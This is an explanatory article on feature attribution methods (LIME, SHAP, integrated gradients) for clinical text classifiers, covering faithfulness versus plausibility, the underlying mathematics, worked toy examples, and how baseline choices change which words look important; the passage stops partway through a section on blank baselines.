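# Feature attribution for clinical text classifiers: what token-level importance does and does not show about model reasoning

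## What is a highlighted clinical note meant to show?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution score. In a clinical note, the parts are words or word pieces, and each score is supposed to measure how much that part contributed to a prediction about the patient. Software usually shows the scores as colours, for instance red behind words that pushed the prediction up and blue behind words that pushed it down. Developers use these displays to check what a model has learned, and some hope to show them to clinicians.

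In a typical example, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, used 467 discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write when patients leave, from adults with kidney stones. They trained a language model called ModernBERT to predict from the summary whether the stay was longer than the group's median. Then they applied LIME, a method that hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. After they filtered out function words and symbols, the words that LIME picked most often included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy" (a camera examination of the bladder). SHAP and integrated gradients, the two methods that matter most in what follows, compute their scores differently, but the display looks the same.

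If one of these summaries appeared on a screen with "cystoscopy" in red and a prediction of "long stay" above it, a urologist would probably find that sensible, but it is much less clear what they can conclude from it.

### From a note to a probability

A clinical text classifier takes a note and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "long stay" and "short stay". The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a rare term like "cystoscopy" may become several tokens. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The layers of the network then adjust each embedding based on the tokens around it, so "stone" after "no" ends up with different numbers from "stone" after "large". The model then condenses the adjusted embeddings into one summary of the note and converts that summary into a probability for each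 label.

Most of these models accept only a limited amount of text. Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, compared several on the notes of US veterans. BioClinicalBERT, a widely used model, takes at most 512 tokens at a time, while Clinical Longformer takes 4,096. They split longer notes into overlapping chunks for BioClinicalBERT and averaged the results. Miok and colleagues cut each summary off at 1,024 tokens. If the last page of a note has no colour, the reason may be only that the model never received that page.

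Clinical text classifiers are usually built to predict outcomes such as length of stay, death, readmission or suicide, or to assign the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for records and billing. A newer use is screening from transcripts of speech. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a dementia classifier that works on people's spoken descriptions of a picture. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, built a system that estimates psychosis risk from 943 interview transcripts. In their system, a large language model first rewrites each part of the interview as a third-person summary, and the classifier receives only the summary. SHAP therefore highlights the language model's words rather than the patient's, which a clinician could easily miss.

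### Why clinical notes are difficult

Clinical notes are long, and their authors type little of the text. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. Notes by residents (doctors in training) had a median length of 10,690 characters. Half of their text was copied from elsewhere in the chart, 34% came from templates and other automatic insertions, and the residents had typed or dictated only 16%. When the researchers checked the copied text in 173 resident notes against orders, laboratory results and scans, they found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note recorded that the team was stopping the heart drug dobutamine, which they had since restarted. A highlighted phrase may therefore be several days old, written by someone other than the note's author, and wrong.

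Much of the repeated text seems to add little information for prediction. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes software that deletes templated passages and keeps only the first instance of copied ones. In a sample of 1,000 patients, it removed 47.3% of the chart text. On separate outcome-prediction tasks, using it changed the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by between −0.011 and +0.018. A model trained on the full notes may still use the templates. If a hospital prints a phrase only for certain patients, that phrase can receive a high attribution score. If one diagnosis appears in five places, an attribution method may divide its importance among them, so that each looks minor.

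In *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to clean up 1,618 neurology notes, and it expanded an average of 15.8 abbreviations per note. Some abbreviations are ambiguous. "MS" can stand for mental status, morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis, and a highlighted "MS" looks the same in each case.

Negation causes a similar problem. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) reports that i2b2, a public set of hospital notes, contains 8,622 mentions of medical problems the patient has, 2,594 of problems the patient does not have, and 131 of problems that concern somebody else, usually a relative. In "Patient denies nausea", highlighting only "nausea" hides the negation. Medical terms also often run over several words. Miok and colleagues point out that scores for single tokens break up a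 term like "chronic kidney disease", although none of its three words means much alone.

### What a score refers to

An attribution score applies to one token at one position in one note. The same word can get a different score two lines later because the words around it differ. Scores also have no clinical unit. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that they are neither probabilities nor clinical effect sizes. A score of 0.2 for "cystoscopy" does not mean that the procedure added 20% to the patient's risk or added days to their stay.

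Researchers often average a word's scores over many notes to describe the model as a whole, and the averaging method affects which words appear important. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde calculated both the mean of the signed scores and the mean of their absolute values. If "pain" raises the prediction in half of the notes and lowers it equally in the other half, its signed mean is zero but its absolute mean is large, so the word looks irrelevant by the first measure and important by the second. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also excluded tokens that appeared fewer than ten times, since a rare word's average may reflect a single talkative participant.

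An average over many notes and an explanation of a single prediction can't replace each other. The urologist wants to know about the patient on the screen, while a hospital considering buying the classifier wants to know how it behaves on thousands of patients. One note with sensible highlights is poor evidence of that behaviour.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The literature uses two standards for judging an explanation, and people often confuse them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions: an explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human reader. The urologist's approval of the red "cystoscopy" is evidence only of plausibility.

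Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that highlights can help users even when they have nothing to do with how the model works. The system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with the nicer-looking highlights, and they would make better decisions as a result. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

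Highlights that look implausible can also misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. In the dementia classifier, which was correct about 83% of the time, many of the top-scoring tokens came from the vocabulary of the picture task or the transcribers' conventions. Few clinicians would find those convincing. The scores also did badly on faithfulness. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the top-scoring tokens, the effect on the prediction was weak or went in the wrong direction.

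A model can highlight plausible words and still be inaccurate. Levy and colleagues found that their explanations picked out suicide-related language, especially in recent notes of the veterans at highest risk. For that group and period, the best language model reached an AUROC of only 0.611 from the text alone, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any summary of a large network leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the highlighting, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem,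 because the tests can disagree across tasks and models.

### Four claims a reader may take from the colours

Someone who looks at the kidney-stone summary could come away with any of these beliefs:

1. The output depends on the highlighted words.
2. The highlighted words name causes of the long stay.
3. The model decides as a clinician would.
4. The model is robust, meaning that it will keep working when the wording, the patients or the hospital change.

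People slide from one to the next without noticing, but each can be true while the next is false.

Suppose that deleting "cystoscopy" from the summary lowers the predicted probability of a long stay from 0.8 to 0.5. The prediction depends on the word, but the examination may not have kept the patient in hospital. A stubborn stone could have led to both the examination and the extra days, and skipping the examination would not have removed the stone. The long stay may also explain the word, because doctors write the discharge summaries in this dataset at the end of the stay, and a patient who stays longer has more time to undergo procedures. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) scores concepts inside the model instead of single words, and reports that palliative care is among the concepts that most raise the predicted risk of death. This does not mean that withholding palliative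 care would save lives.

Now suppose the top word does name a cause, such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that keeps people in hospital. The model's output might still rise whenever the word "sepsis" appears, even in "no signs of sepsis". No clinician would read that phrase the same way as a diagnosis. The model would be relying on a medically valid cue in a way that has little to do with medical judgement.

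Even if the model handles negation properly and weighs infection, kidney function and age much as a urologist would, it could still fail at another hospital. The label "long stay" means longer than the median stay of these 467 patients. Another hospital may send the same patients home two days earlier with a visiting nurse, and the model would then predict the wrong label even if it read the note correctly. Doctors there may also use abbreviations that were rare in the model's training data.

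One of these claims can be true while another is false, though. For example, a classifier could stay accurate in many hospitals by relying on a section heading that they all happen to print, without making decisions the way a clinician would.

### How attribution came to clinical notes

The first claims for highlighted notes were modest, as an early study shows. In *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019) trained a network on intensive-care records to predict, among other things, a patient's main discharge diagnosis. To see which words mattered, they ran a version of the model on a single discharge summary and applied integrated gradients. The method moved the word embeddings from all zeros to their actual values in 20 steps and added up how the output responded to each word at each step.

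In the excerpts that Kemp and colleagues published, their model responded most strongly to the words that followed "discharge diagnoses". It barely responded when the same disease came up elsewhere, as in a remark that the patient had "no family history" of diabetes. A simpler comparison model, which ignored word order, responded to key terms throughout the note. Kemp and colleagues took this as a sign that their model used context, which seems fair for the handful of notes they showed. It also suggests that the model was mostly finding a diagnosis that a doctor had already written under a heading, which is useful but different from diagnosing the patient.

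Attribution methods of this sort were slow to catch on. *From explainable to interpretable deep learning for natural language processing in healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers published from 2018 to 2022. The most common method, used in 11 papers, was displaying attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that govern how much it draws on each token. LIME and SHAP appeared in three papers each. All but five papers explained single predictions rather than the model as a whole. Jacovi and Goldberg had already noted in 2020 that several researchers had questioned whether attention weights were faithful at all.

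The attribution method has changed less since then than the models have. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) applies integrated gradients to the notes of intensive-care patients much as the 2019 study did, but with a newer language model and 25 steps instead of the 20 that Kemp and colleagues used.

Some authors now put more weight on the scores. Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026), in *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, trained BioClinicalBERT on notes from routine check-ups of young children at Duke University Health System. On 7,016 later visits, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with the diagnosis codes (AUROC 0.99). They used a form of SHAP that scores whole phrases, which avoids breaking up medical terms, and averaged the results over notes. "Expressive speech delay" and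 "speech delay" ranked near the top. Shu and colleagues write that this confirms that the model's "decisions are grounded in clinically relevant reasoning".

That sentence goes straight from the first claim to the third. The scores are decent evidence that the output depends on phrases about delayed speech, which is expected because those phrases practically restate the label. They are weaker evidence about the model's reasoning, because a high average for "speech delay" doesn't show what the model does with "no concern for speech delay", which a clinician would read as the opposite. Robustness is also uncertain, because the training and test notes came from the same health system, which uses the same templates for all of these check-ups.

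## How do SHAP and integrated gradients score each token?

Shu and colleagues used SHAP to compute the scores they averaged for "speech delay", and Kemp and colleagues used integrated gradients to compute the scores they plotted for a discharge summary. Both methods take the difference between the classifier's output for the note and its output for a baseline (a reference input meant to carry no information, such as a text of blanks), and divide it among the tokens. If the classifier gives 0.80 for the note and 0.30 for the baseline, the methods divide 0.50 among the tokens. SHAP calculates each token's share by switching whole tokens on and off. Integrated gradients moves all the tokens together from the baseline to the note in small steps, and tracks how sensitive the output is to each token along the way.

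### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning, with input features (here, tokens) as the players and the model's output as the winnings. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

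$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq T\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|T|-|S|-1)!}{|T|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$T$ is the set of all tokens in the note, and $S$ is any subset that leaves out token $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, so the expression in square brackets is the change in output from adding token $i$ to $S$. The sum runs over every possible $S$ because a token can affect the output a lot or not at all, depending on which other tokens are present.

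The fraction weights each set $S$ by the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$ when all the tokens are added to an empty note in random order. Of the $|T|!$ possible orders, $|S|!(|T|-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because the tokens in $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before token $i$ and the rest in $(|T|-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. In a three-token note, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, each of the other two tokens alone gets 1/6, and the pair gets 1/3. *TextGenSHAP* (2023), which adapts the method to long documents, writes the formula as an average over random orders, which is easier to remember and gives the same number.

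### What stands in for a missing token

A classifier can't process a note with missing tokens, so $v(S)$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee define it as the classifier's average output given only the tokens in $S$. For "patient denies" followed by a gap, this means averaging the output over all the words that could fill the gap, weighted by how often each one does. This is hard to compute, so they offer two approximations. The first treats the missing features as independent of the known ones, which can change the scores whenever the features are related, as the words of a note nearly always are. The second also replaces the missing features with their averages, which is correct only if the model is linear.

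For text, the SHAP software uses a cruder method. According to the documentation of its text masker, it replaces each absent token with the tokenizer's mask symbol, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. It can merge a run of masked tokens into one symbol, and it produces a single masked text rather than averaging over several. If the mask symbol is [MASK], removing the first and last words of "Patient denies nausea" gives "[MASK] denies [MASK]".

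Real notes don't look like this, and a classifier trained on whole notes may respond oddly to such fragments. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspected that Shapley methods in general could produce some scores that are artefacts of combinations absent from the training data.

### Approximating the Shapley value

A 512-token note has $2^{512}$ subsets, about $10^{154}$, and the exact formula needs the model's output for every one. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapBPT*, a paper on image classifiers, that the exact calculation is at least #P-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for models in general. All SHAP scores for notes of this length are therefore estimates.

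KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same 2017 paper, samples some of the subsets. It masks many different sets of tokens, records the output each time, and fits a simple additive model in which every token has one coefficient. The fit does not treat all the masked copies equally. If $k$ of the note's $M$ tokens are present in a copy, its weight is

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

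Lundberg and Lee proved that, with this weight and every subset included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Nearly empty and nearly full copies count most. For $M=512$, the copies with a single token present have a combined weight of 1, compared with about 0.008 for those with 256 tokens present. The completely full and completely empty copies get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two copies.

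LIME, which Miok and colleagues ran on their kidney-stone summaries, also takes its scores from an additive model fitted to masked copies of the note. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original note and adds a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. If it treats the note as a bag of words, it removes every "pain" at once, so the word gets one score for the whole note. The main difference from KernelSHAP is that LIME's designers chose the weights by judgement, so its coefficients need not equal the Shapley values or add up to the difference in output.

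Sampling makes SHAP and LIME slower than integrated gradients. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated that explaining 137,778 death-risk predictions, made from coded health records rather than notes, would take KernelSHAP 300 hours and LIME 64 hours. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME. The gap was far larger on general text in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, where Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) measured 11.6 seconds per text for SHAP, 3.9 for LIME and 0.02 for integrated gradients. Different settings probably explain much of this discrepancy, since Leemann and colleagues gave LIME 5,000 masked copies per text and Fan and colleagues gave it 200.

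### Partition SHAP

For text, the SHAP software normally uses a different approximation, called the partition method. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older documentation notebook, lists it as the default for text and images. The method arranges the tokens in a tree by splitting the note into two groups, then splitting each group again until only single tokens remain. The software then computes Owen values, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines as Shapley values that count only the orders in which the members of each group follow one another. For a token in one group, the other groups join "all or nothing", as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) puts it.

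Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. Let $Q$ be the tokens already present, and let token $i$ belong to a group $G$ that splits into $A$ and $B$, with $i$ in $A$. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q,G)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,A)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup B,A)$$

The method scores the token once with the neighbouring half absent and once with it present, then averages the two scores. When a group does not split any further, the method divides the group's effect equally among its members.

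The tree can change the scores even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.6 only when "chronic", "kidney" and "disease" are all present. Each word's Shapley value is 0.2. If the tree first separates "chronic" from "kidney disease", the Owen values are 0.3 for "chronic" and 0.15 for each of the other words. If it first separates "chronic kidney" from "disease", they are 0.3 for "disease" and 0.15 for each of the others.

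In exchange, the method needs far fewer model runs. According to the documentation of SHAP's partition explainer, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens for a balanced tree. Rashid and colleagues put it at $4^d$ for a tree of depth $d$, which comes to 262,144 runs for 512 tokens. Even this is too many for everyday use. An older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* sets a default limit of 500 runs. The full and empty texts take two of these, and each split takes two more, so the software can make 249 splits. It would need at least 511 to separate all 512 tokens.

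The software splits the groups with the largest effects first, which is a sensible use of a limited number of model runs. But many tokens will get an equal share of their group's score. A sentence may be uniformly pale red only because the software reached the run limit before dividing it.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs no masks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the note itself can be misleading, though. If a summary mentions sepsis so often that the predicted risk is already close to 1, a slightly stronger "sepsis" signal changes almost nothing. The gradient is then near zero, although the word did much to push the risk up. To avoid this, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

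$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $j$ picks out one of the numbers that make up the input. At $\alpha=0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha=0.5$ an even blend, and at $\alpha=1$ the note. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that number $j$ travels. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

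$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)\approx(x_j-x'_j)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference in output, and to add steps if they don't.

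The line has to run through the embeddings because there is nothing halfway between two words. A tokenizer stores "pneumonia" as an entry number in a vocabulary list, and the entry 50 places further down is an unrelated word, but an embedding can be scaled smoothly from zero to its full values. The model's output for the "pneumonia" embedding scaled to 40% is mathematically well defined, even though no note could produce that input. So integrated gradients, like SHAP, depends partly on how the model behaves on inputs that aren't real text. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that even the all-zero baseline they recommend for text is not a valid input, and a different baseline would give different scores.

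BioClinicalBERT represents each token by 768 numbers, and the formula gives a separate value to each one. A 512-token note therefore yields 393,216 values, too many to read individually, so developers usually add up the 768 values for each token. The token totals still sum to the difference in output. However, positive and negative values can cancel within a token, so a total near zero does not prove that the model ignored the word. Some developers might prefer to use the length of the 768-number vector, which avoids cancellation, but lengths don't show the direction of a token's effect and don't sum to the difference in output.

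### "No pneumonia" by both methods

A two-word phrase is short enough to work out by hand. Take a toy pneumonia classifier with the output

$$f=0.10+0.8p-0.7np$$

where $p$ is 1 if "pneumonia" is present and 0 if not, and $n$ does the same for "no". The output is 0.10 for the empty text, 0.90 for "pneumonia", 0.10 for "no" and 0.20 for "no pneumonia". This model handles negation well. The word "no" has no effect by itself but cancels most of the effect of "pneumonia".

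Each token's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over the two orders in which the tokens can be added. If "pneumonia" is added first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.90, and "no" then lowers it to 0.20. If "no" is added first, the output stays at 0.10, and "pneumonia" then raises it to 0.20. The averages are $(0.80+0.10)/2=+0.45$ for "pneumonia" and $(-0.70+0)/2=-0.35$ for "no".

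Integrated gradients increases $p$ and $n$ together from 0 to 1, with both equal to $\alpha$. Along this path, the gradient for "pneumonia" is $0.8-0.7n = 0.8-0.7\alpha$, which averages 0.45. The gradient for "no" is $-0.7p = -0.7\alpha$, which averages −0.35. Both methods give the same two scores, which add up to 0.10, the output of 0.20 minus the baseline output of 0.10.

The number of steps affects the result even in this example. With 20 steps, the sum formula gives +0.4325 and −0.3675, which add up to 0.065 instead of 0.10. With 300 steps, the total is 0.098.

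The two methods agree because the toy function contains only sums and products of on/off switches. They can diverge on real networks, which are more complicated. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where the first goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

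The urologist would see "pneumonia" in strong red and "no" in blue beside it, even though the note rules pneumonia out. A model can produce this display without handling the negation, although the colors could suggest otherwise. The comparison model is $g=0.10+0.45p-0.35n$, a raw score that can fall below zero.

| Text | Output of $f$ | Output of $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "pneumonia" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
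| "no" | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| "no pneumonia" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In $g$, the word "no" subtracts 0.35 wherever it occurs, including in "pneumonia, no fever". Yet both methods give "pneumonia" +0.45 and "no" −0.35 for either model. The models differ in the interaction, the part of the output that depends on the two words occurring together. It equals $0.20-0.90-0.10+0.10=-0.70$ for $f$ and zero for $g$. Both methods add half of the interaction to each word's score, so the scores for $f$ don't show it separately.

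An older version of the partition code has an optional mode that calculates this interaction and stores it with the pair. The code then passes it down to the single tokens before returning their scores. A developer can retrieve the pair's value from a separate output, but someone who looks only at the coloured tokens will not see it.

The scores also don't predict how deleting a word changes the output. Deleting "pneumonia" lowers the output by 0.10, not 0.45, and deleting "no" raises it by 0.70, not 0.35. LIME's scores can come closer to these changes, depending on how it weights the four texts. With equal weights, it returns +0.45 and −0.35 again, although its additive model then predicts 0.375 for the full phrase. If it gives almost no weight to the empty text, which resembles the original least, the scores approach +0.10 and −0.70.

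### What the axioms guarantee

Defenders of both methods rely on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution method should arguably have. The main ones are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee's version is called local accuracy.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero score.
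- Dummy: a feature that the model's function does not depend on gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

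Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley value is the only additive method with local accuracy, consistency and missingness, which gives absent features a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. These theorems are compatible because the Shapley value averages over many paths, one for each order in which the tokens can be added.

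These guarantees are theorems, but they establish less than people tend to assume. Completeness only requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the note and its output for the baseline. A method that gave the whole difference to the first token of every note would satisfy it. The guarantees for Shapley values apply to exact values, and estimates can violate them. If partition SHAP stops before it splits a group, a word in that group that the model ignores still receives a share of the group's score, which violates the dummy axiom.

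Because integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, it must give identical scores to two networks that always produce the same outputs, even if they get there by different internal steps. The scores therefore can't show which steps a network took. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or "the logic employed by the network".

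The axioms also don't specify the baseline or what it means for a token to be absent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable as mathematics, but it probably won't satisfy a hospital that gets two different lists of important words for one patient.

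### Why additive scores fit transformers poorly

An additive model gives each token a fixed weight and sums the weights. SHAP does not assume that the classifier is additive, and a Shapley value is a well-defined average for any function. Leemann and colleagues argue that the scores cannot be read additively for transformers, the type of network behind BERT, its clinical versions and most current language models. People often read them that way, assuming for example that removing a word scored +0.2 would lower the output by 0.2.

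Their proof starts from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. The attention weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average. If a text repeats one word five times, the model averages five identical vectors and returns the same output as it would for the word alone. In an additive model, each repetition would shift the output by the same amount. No setting of the transformer's parameters can reproduce that, except in trivial cases such as a model with a constant output. Leemann and colleagues extend the argument to networks with many layers.

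The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position and could in principle allow a real transformer to count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of realistic size could not learn to do this for every possible text, and they also tested ordinary models that have positional embeddings. They generated artificial texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to predict labels based on the sum of the weights. When they repeated the word "perfect" more and more often, the outputs of simple fully connected networks rose in line with the sum, while the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant.

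SHAP should have given each "perfect" a score of 1.5. Its scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. But these transformers had not learned the additive rule, and SHAP may have accurately described what they did learn. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against treating the scores as facts about the data than against SHAP itself. It also lends some support to the worry that a diagnosis copied into several places can look minor in each.

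Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative, SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers. The value is the output that the token would produce alone, and the importance determines its weight in the average when other tokens are present. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. But SHAP ranked tokens about as well as SLALOM. Both had an average AOPC of 0.032, a measure that summarises how the output changes as tokens are inserted in order of their scores. Additive scores may therefore be adequate for finding the influential words but poor for predicting how much the output would change without them.

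SLALOM can represent the toy model's response to "no pneumonia". If the outputs are treated as log odds (a rescaled form of the probability), "pneumonia" can have a value of 0.90 and "no" a value of 0.10 with seven times the weight. The average is then $(0.90+7\times0.10)/8=0.20$, which matches the toy model's output. But SLALOM ignores word order, so it gives the same output for "no pneumonia, fever" and "no fever, pneumonia". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases or clauses. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) also criticises many attribution methods for transformers because they score features independently and miss interactions between pairs.

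### Choices that change the display

Even with the method settled, developers make several further decisions that affect which words look important.

One choice is whether to explain the probability or the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability. Sarpong and Commey define their scores for logits, while Sundararajan and colleagues use outputs between 0 and 1. ferret, a library for explaining text classifiers, passes probabilities to SHAP. *IG-Lens* (2026), which traces a language model's probabilities through its layers, points out that contributions that add up in logits do not add up in probabilities, because the conversion is strongly nonlinear.

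Suppose the logit starts at −2 and each of three words adds 3. The first word raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73, the second to 0.98 and the third to 0.999. The words act independently in logits, but in probabilities each word's effect depends on which others are already present. This interaction comes only from the change of scale. Additional evidence can also look negligible when the prediction is already confident. Logit scores can also mislead when there are several labels, because a word that raises every label's logit equally gets a positive score for each label without changing any of the probabilities.

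Scores also depend on the unit of text. The SHAP tutorial *Using custom functions and tokenizers* shows how to supply a custom tokenizer, which determines whether SHAP scores words, word pieces or something else. If "cystoscopy" consists of three pieces with scores of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, the word's total is +0.3 and its average is +0.1, but only the total keeps the scores complete. Masking the whole word at once can give a different score from either, for the same reason that the grouping mattered in "chronic kidney disease".

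Absolute values hide whether a word raises or lowers the output. Leemann and colleagues used them to compare scores with words that people had marked as relevant, which makes sense because those marks have no sign. Showing them to a clinician would be risky, because "no" and "pneumonia" would appear in the same colour, at 0.35 and 0.45, as if both supported the same conclusion.

Averages across notes often use absolute values too, as in the feature rankings in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*, part of another explanation library. Developers also have to decide whether to average over every mention of a word or to add up the mentions within each note first, which can rank copied phrases higher.

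Neither option recovers the interaction. If half the texts given to the toy model $f$ read "pneumonia" and half read "no pneumonia", the word "pneumonia" scores +0.80 in the first half and +0.45 in the second, for an average of +0.625. For a model that ignores "no", with an output of $0.10+0.8p$, the average is +0.80. Both models would put "pneumonia" at the top of the list, and a hospital that saw only the list could not tell which model handles negation.

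## How does the baseline change which words look important?

Every attribution score depends on a comparison with another input, called the baseline, but a urologist reading a discharge summary coloured by these scores can't see which baseline was used. Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of baseline in the question "Compared to what?" A blank text, an average patient and a healthy patient are all defensible answers, but the highest-scoring words can differ depending on which one is used.

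### One note, two hospitals

Suppose a simple classifier scores the likelihood of a long stay as

$$f=2a+b$$

where $a$ is 1 if the summary contains "stent" (a tube that keeps the ureter open) and $b$ is 1 if it contains "opioid". One patient's summary contains both words, so the output is 3. For a linear model like this, SHAP and integrated gradients agree: each word's score is its weight times the difference between its value in the note and its value in the baseline.

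With a baseline of zeros, "stent" scores 2 and "opioid" scores 1. If the developers instead use averages from the validation set, the notes they held out for tuning, the ranking can change. At their hospital, 90% of those notes contain "stent" and 10% contain "opioid", so the baseline is $a=0.9$ and $b=0.1$. The scores become $2(1-0.9)=0.2$ for "stent" and $1-0.1=0.9$ for "opioid", which now ranks first. At a second hospital, where the percentages are reversed, "stent" ranks first again.

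| Baseline | Output at the baseline | "stent" | "opioid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| First hospital's averages | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second hospital's averages | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The model and the note are the same in every row. Each pair of scores adds up to 3 minus the output at the baseline, so all the pairs satisfy completeness and it gives no basis for choosing between them. Scores against the zero baseline show how the output builds up from its value at a zero input. Scores against the averages show why this patient's output is higher than a typical patient's. At the first hospital, a stent explains little of that difference because nearly every patient has one. The second row therefore doesn't show that the model gives more weight to opioids.

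Using averages as the baseline can also give a score to a word that isn't in the note. If a note from the first hospital doesn't mention "stent", the missing word scores $2(0-0.9)=-1.8$. A clinician might want to know that, but a highlighted note can't show it because there is no word to highlight. Transformers process only the tokens that are present, so they have no input position for a missing word.

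### Blank baselines

Most developers who explain text classifiers use some kind of blank input as the baseline. Three kinds are common, and each depends on a different assumption about how the model treats missing text.

One baseline replaces each token's embedding with a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for text. They want the baseline to have a near-zero output and to convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the scores describe the input and not the baseline. But the zero vector is also a point in the embedding space, and a model may not treat it as an absence of signal.

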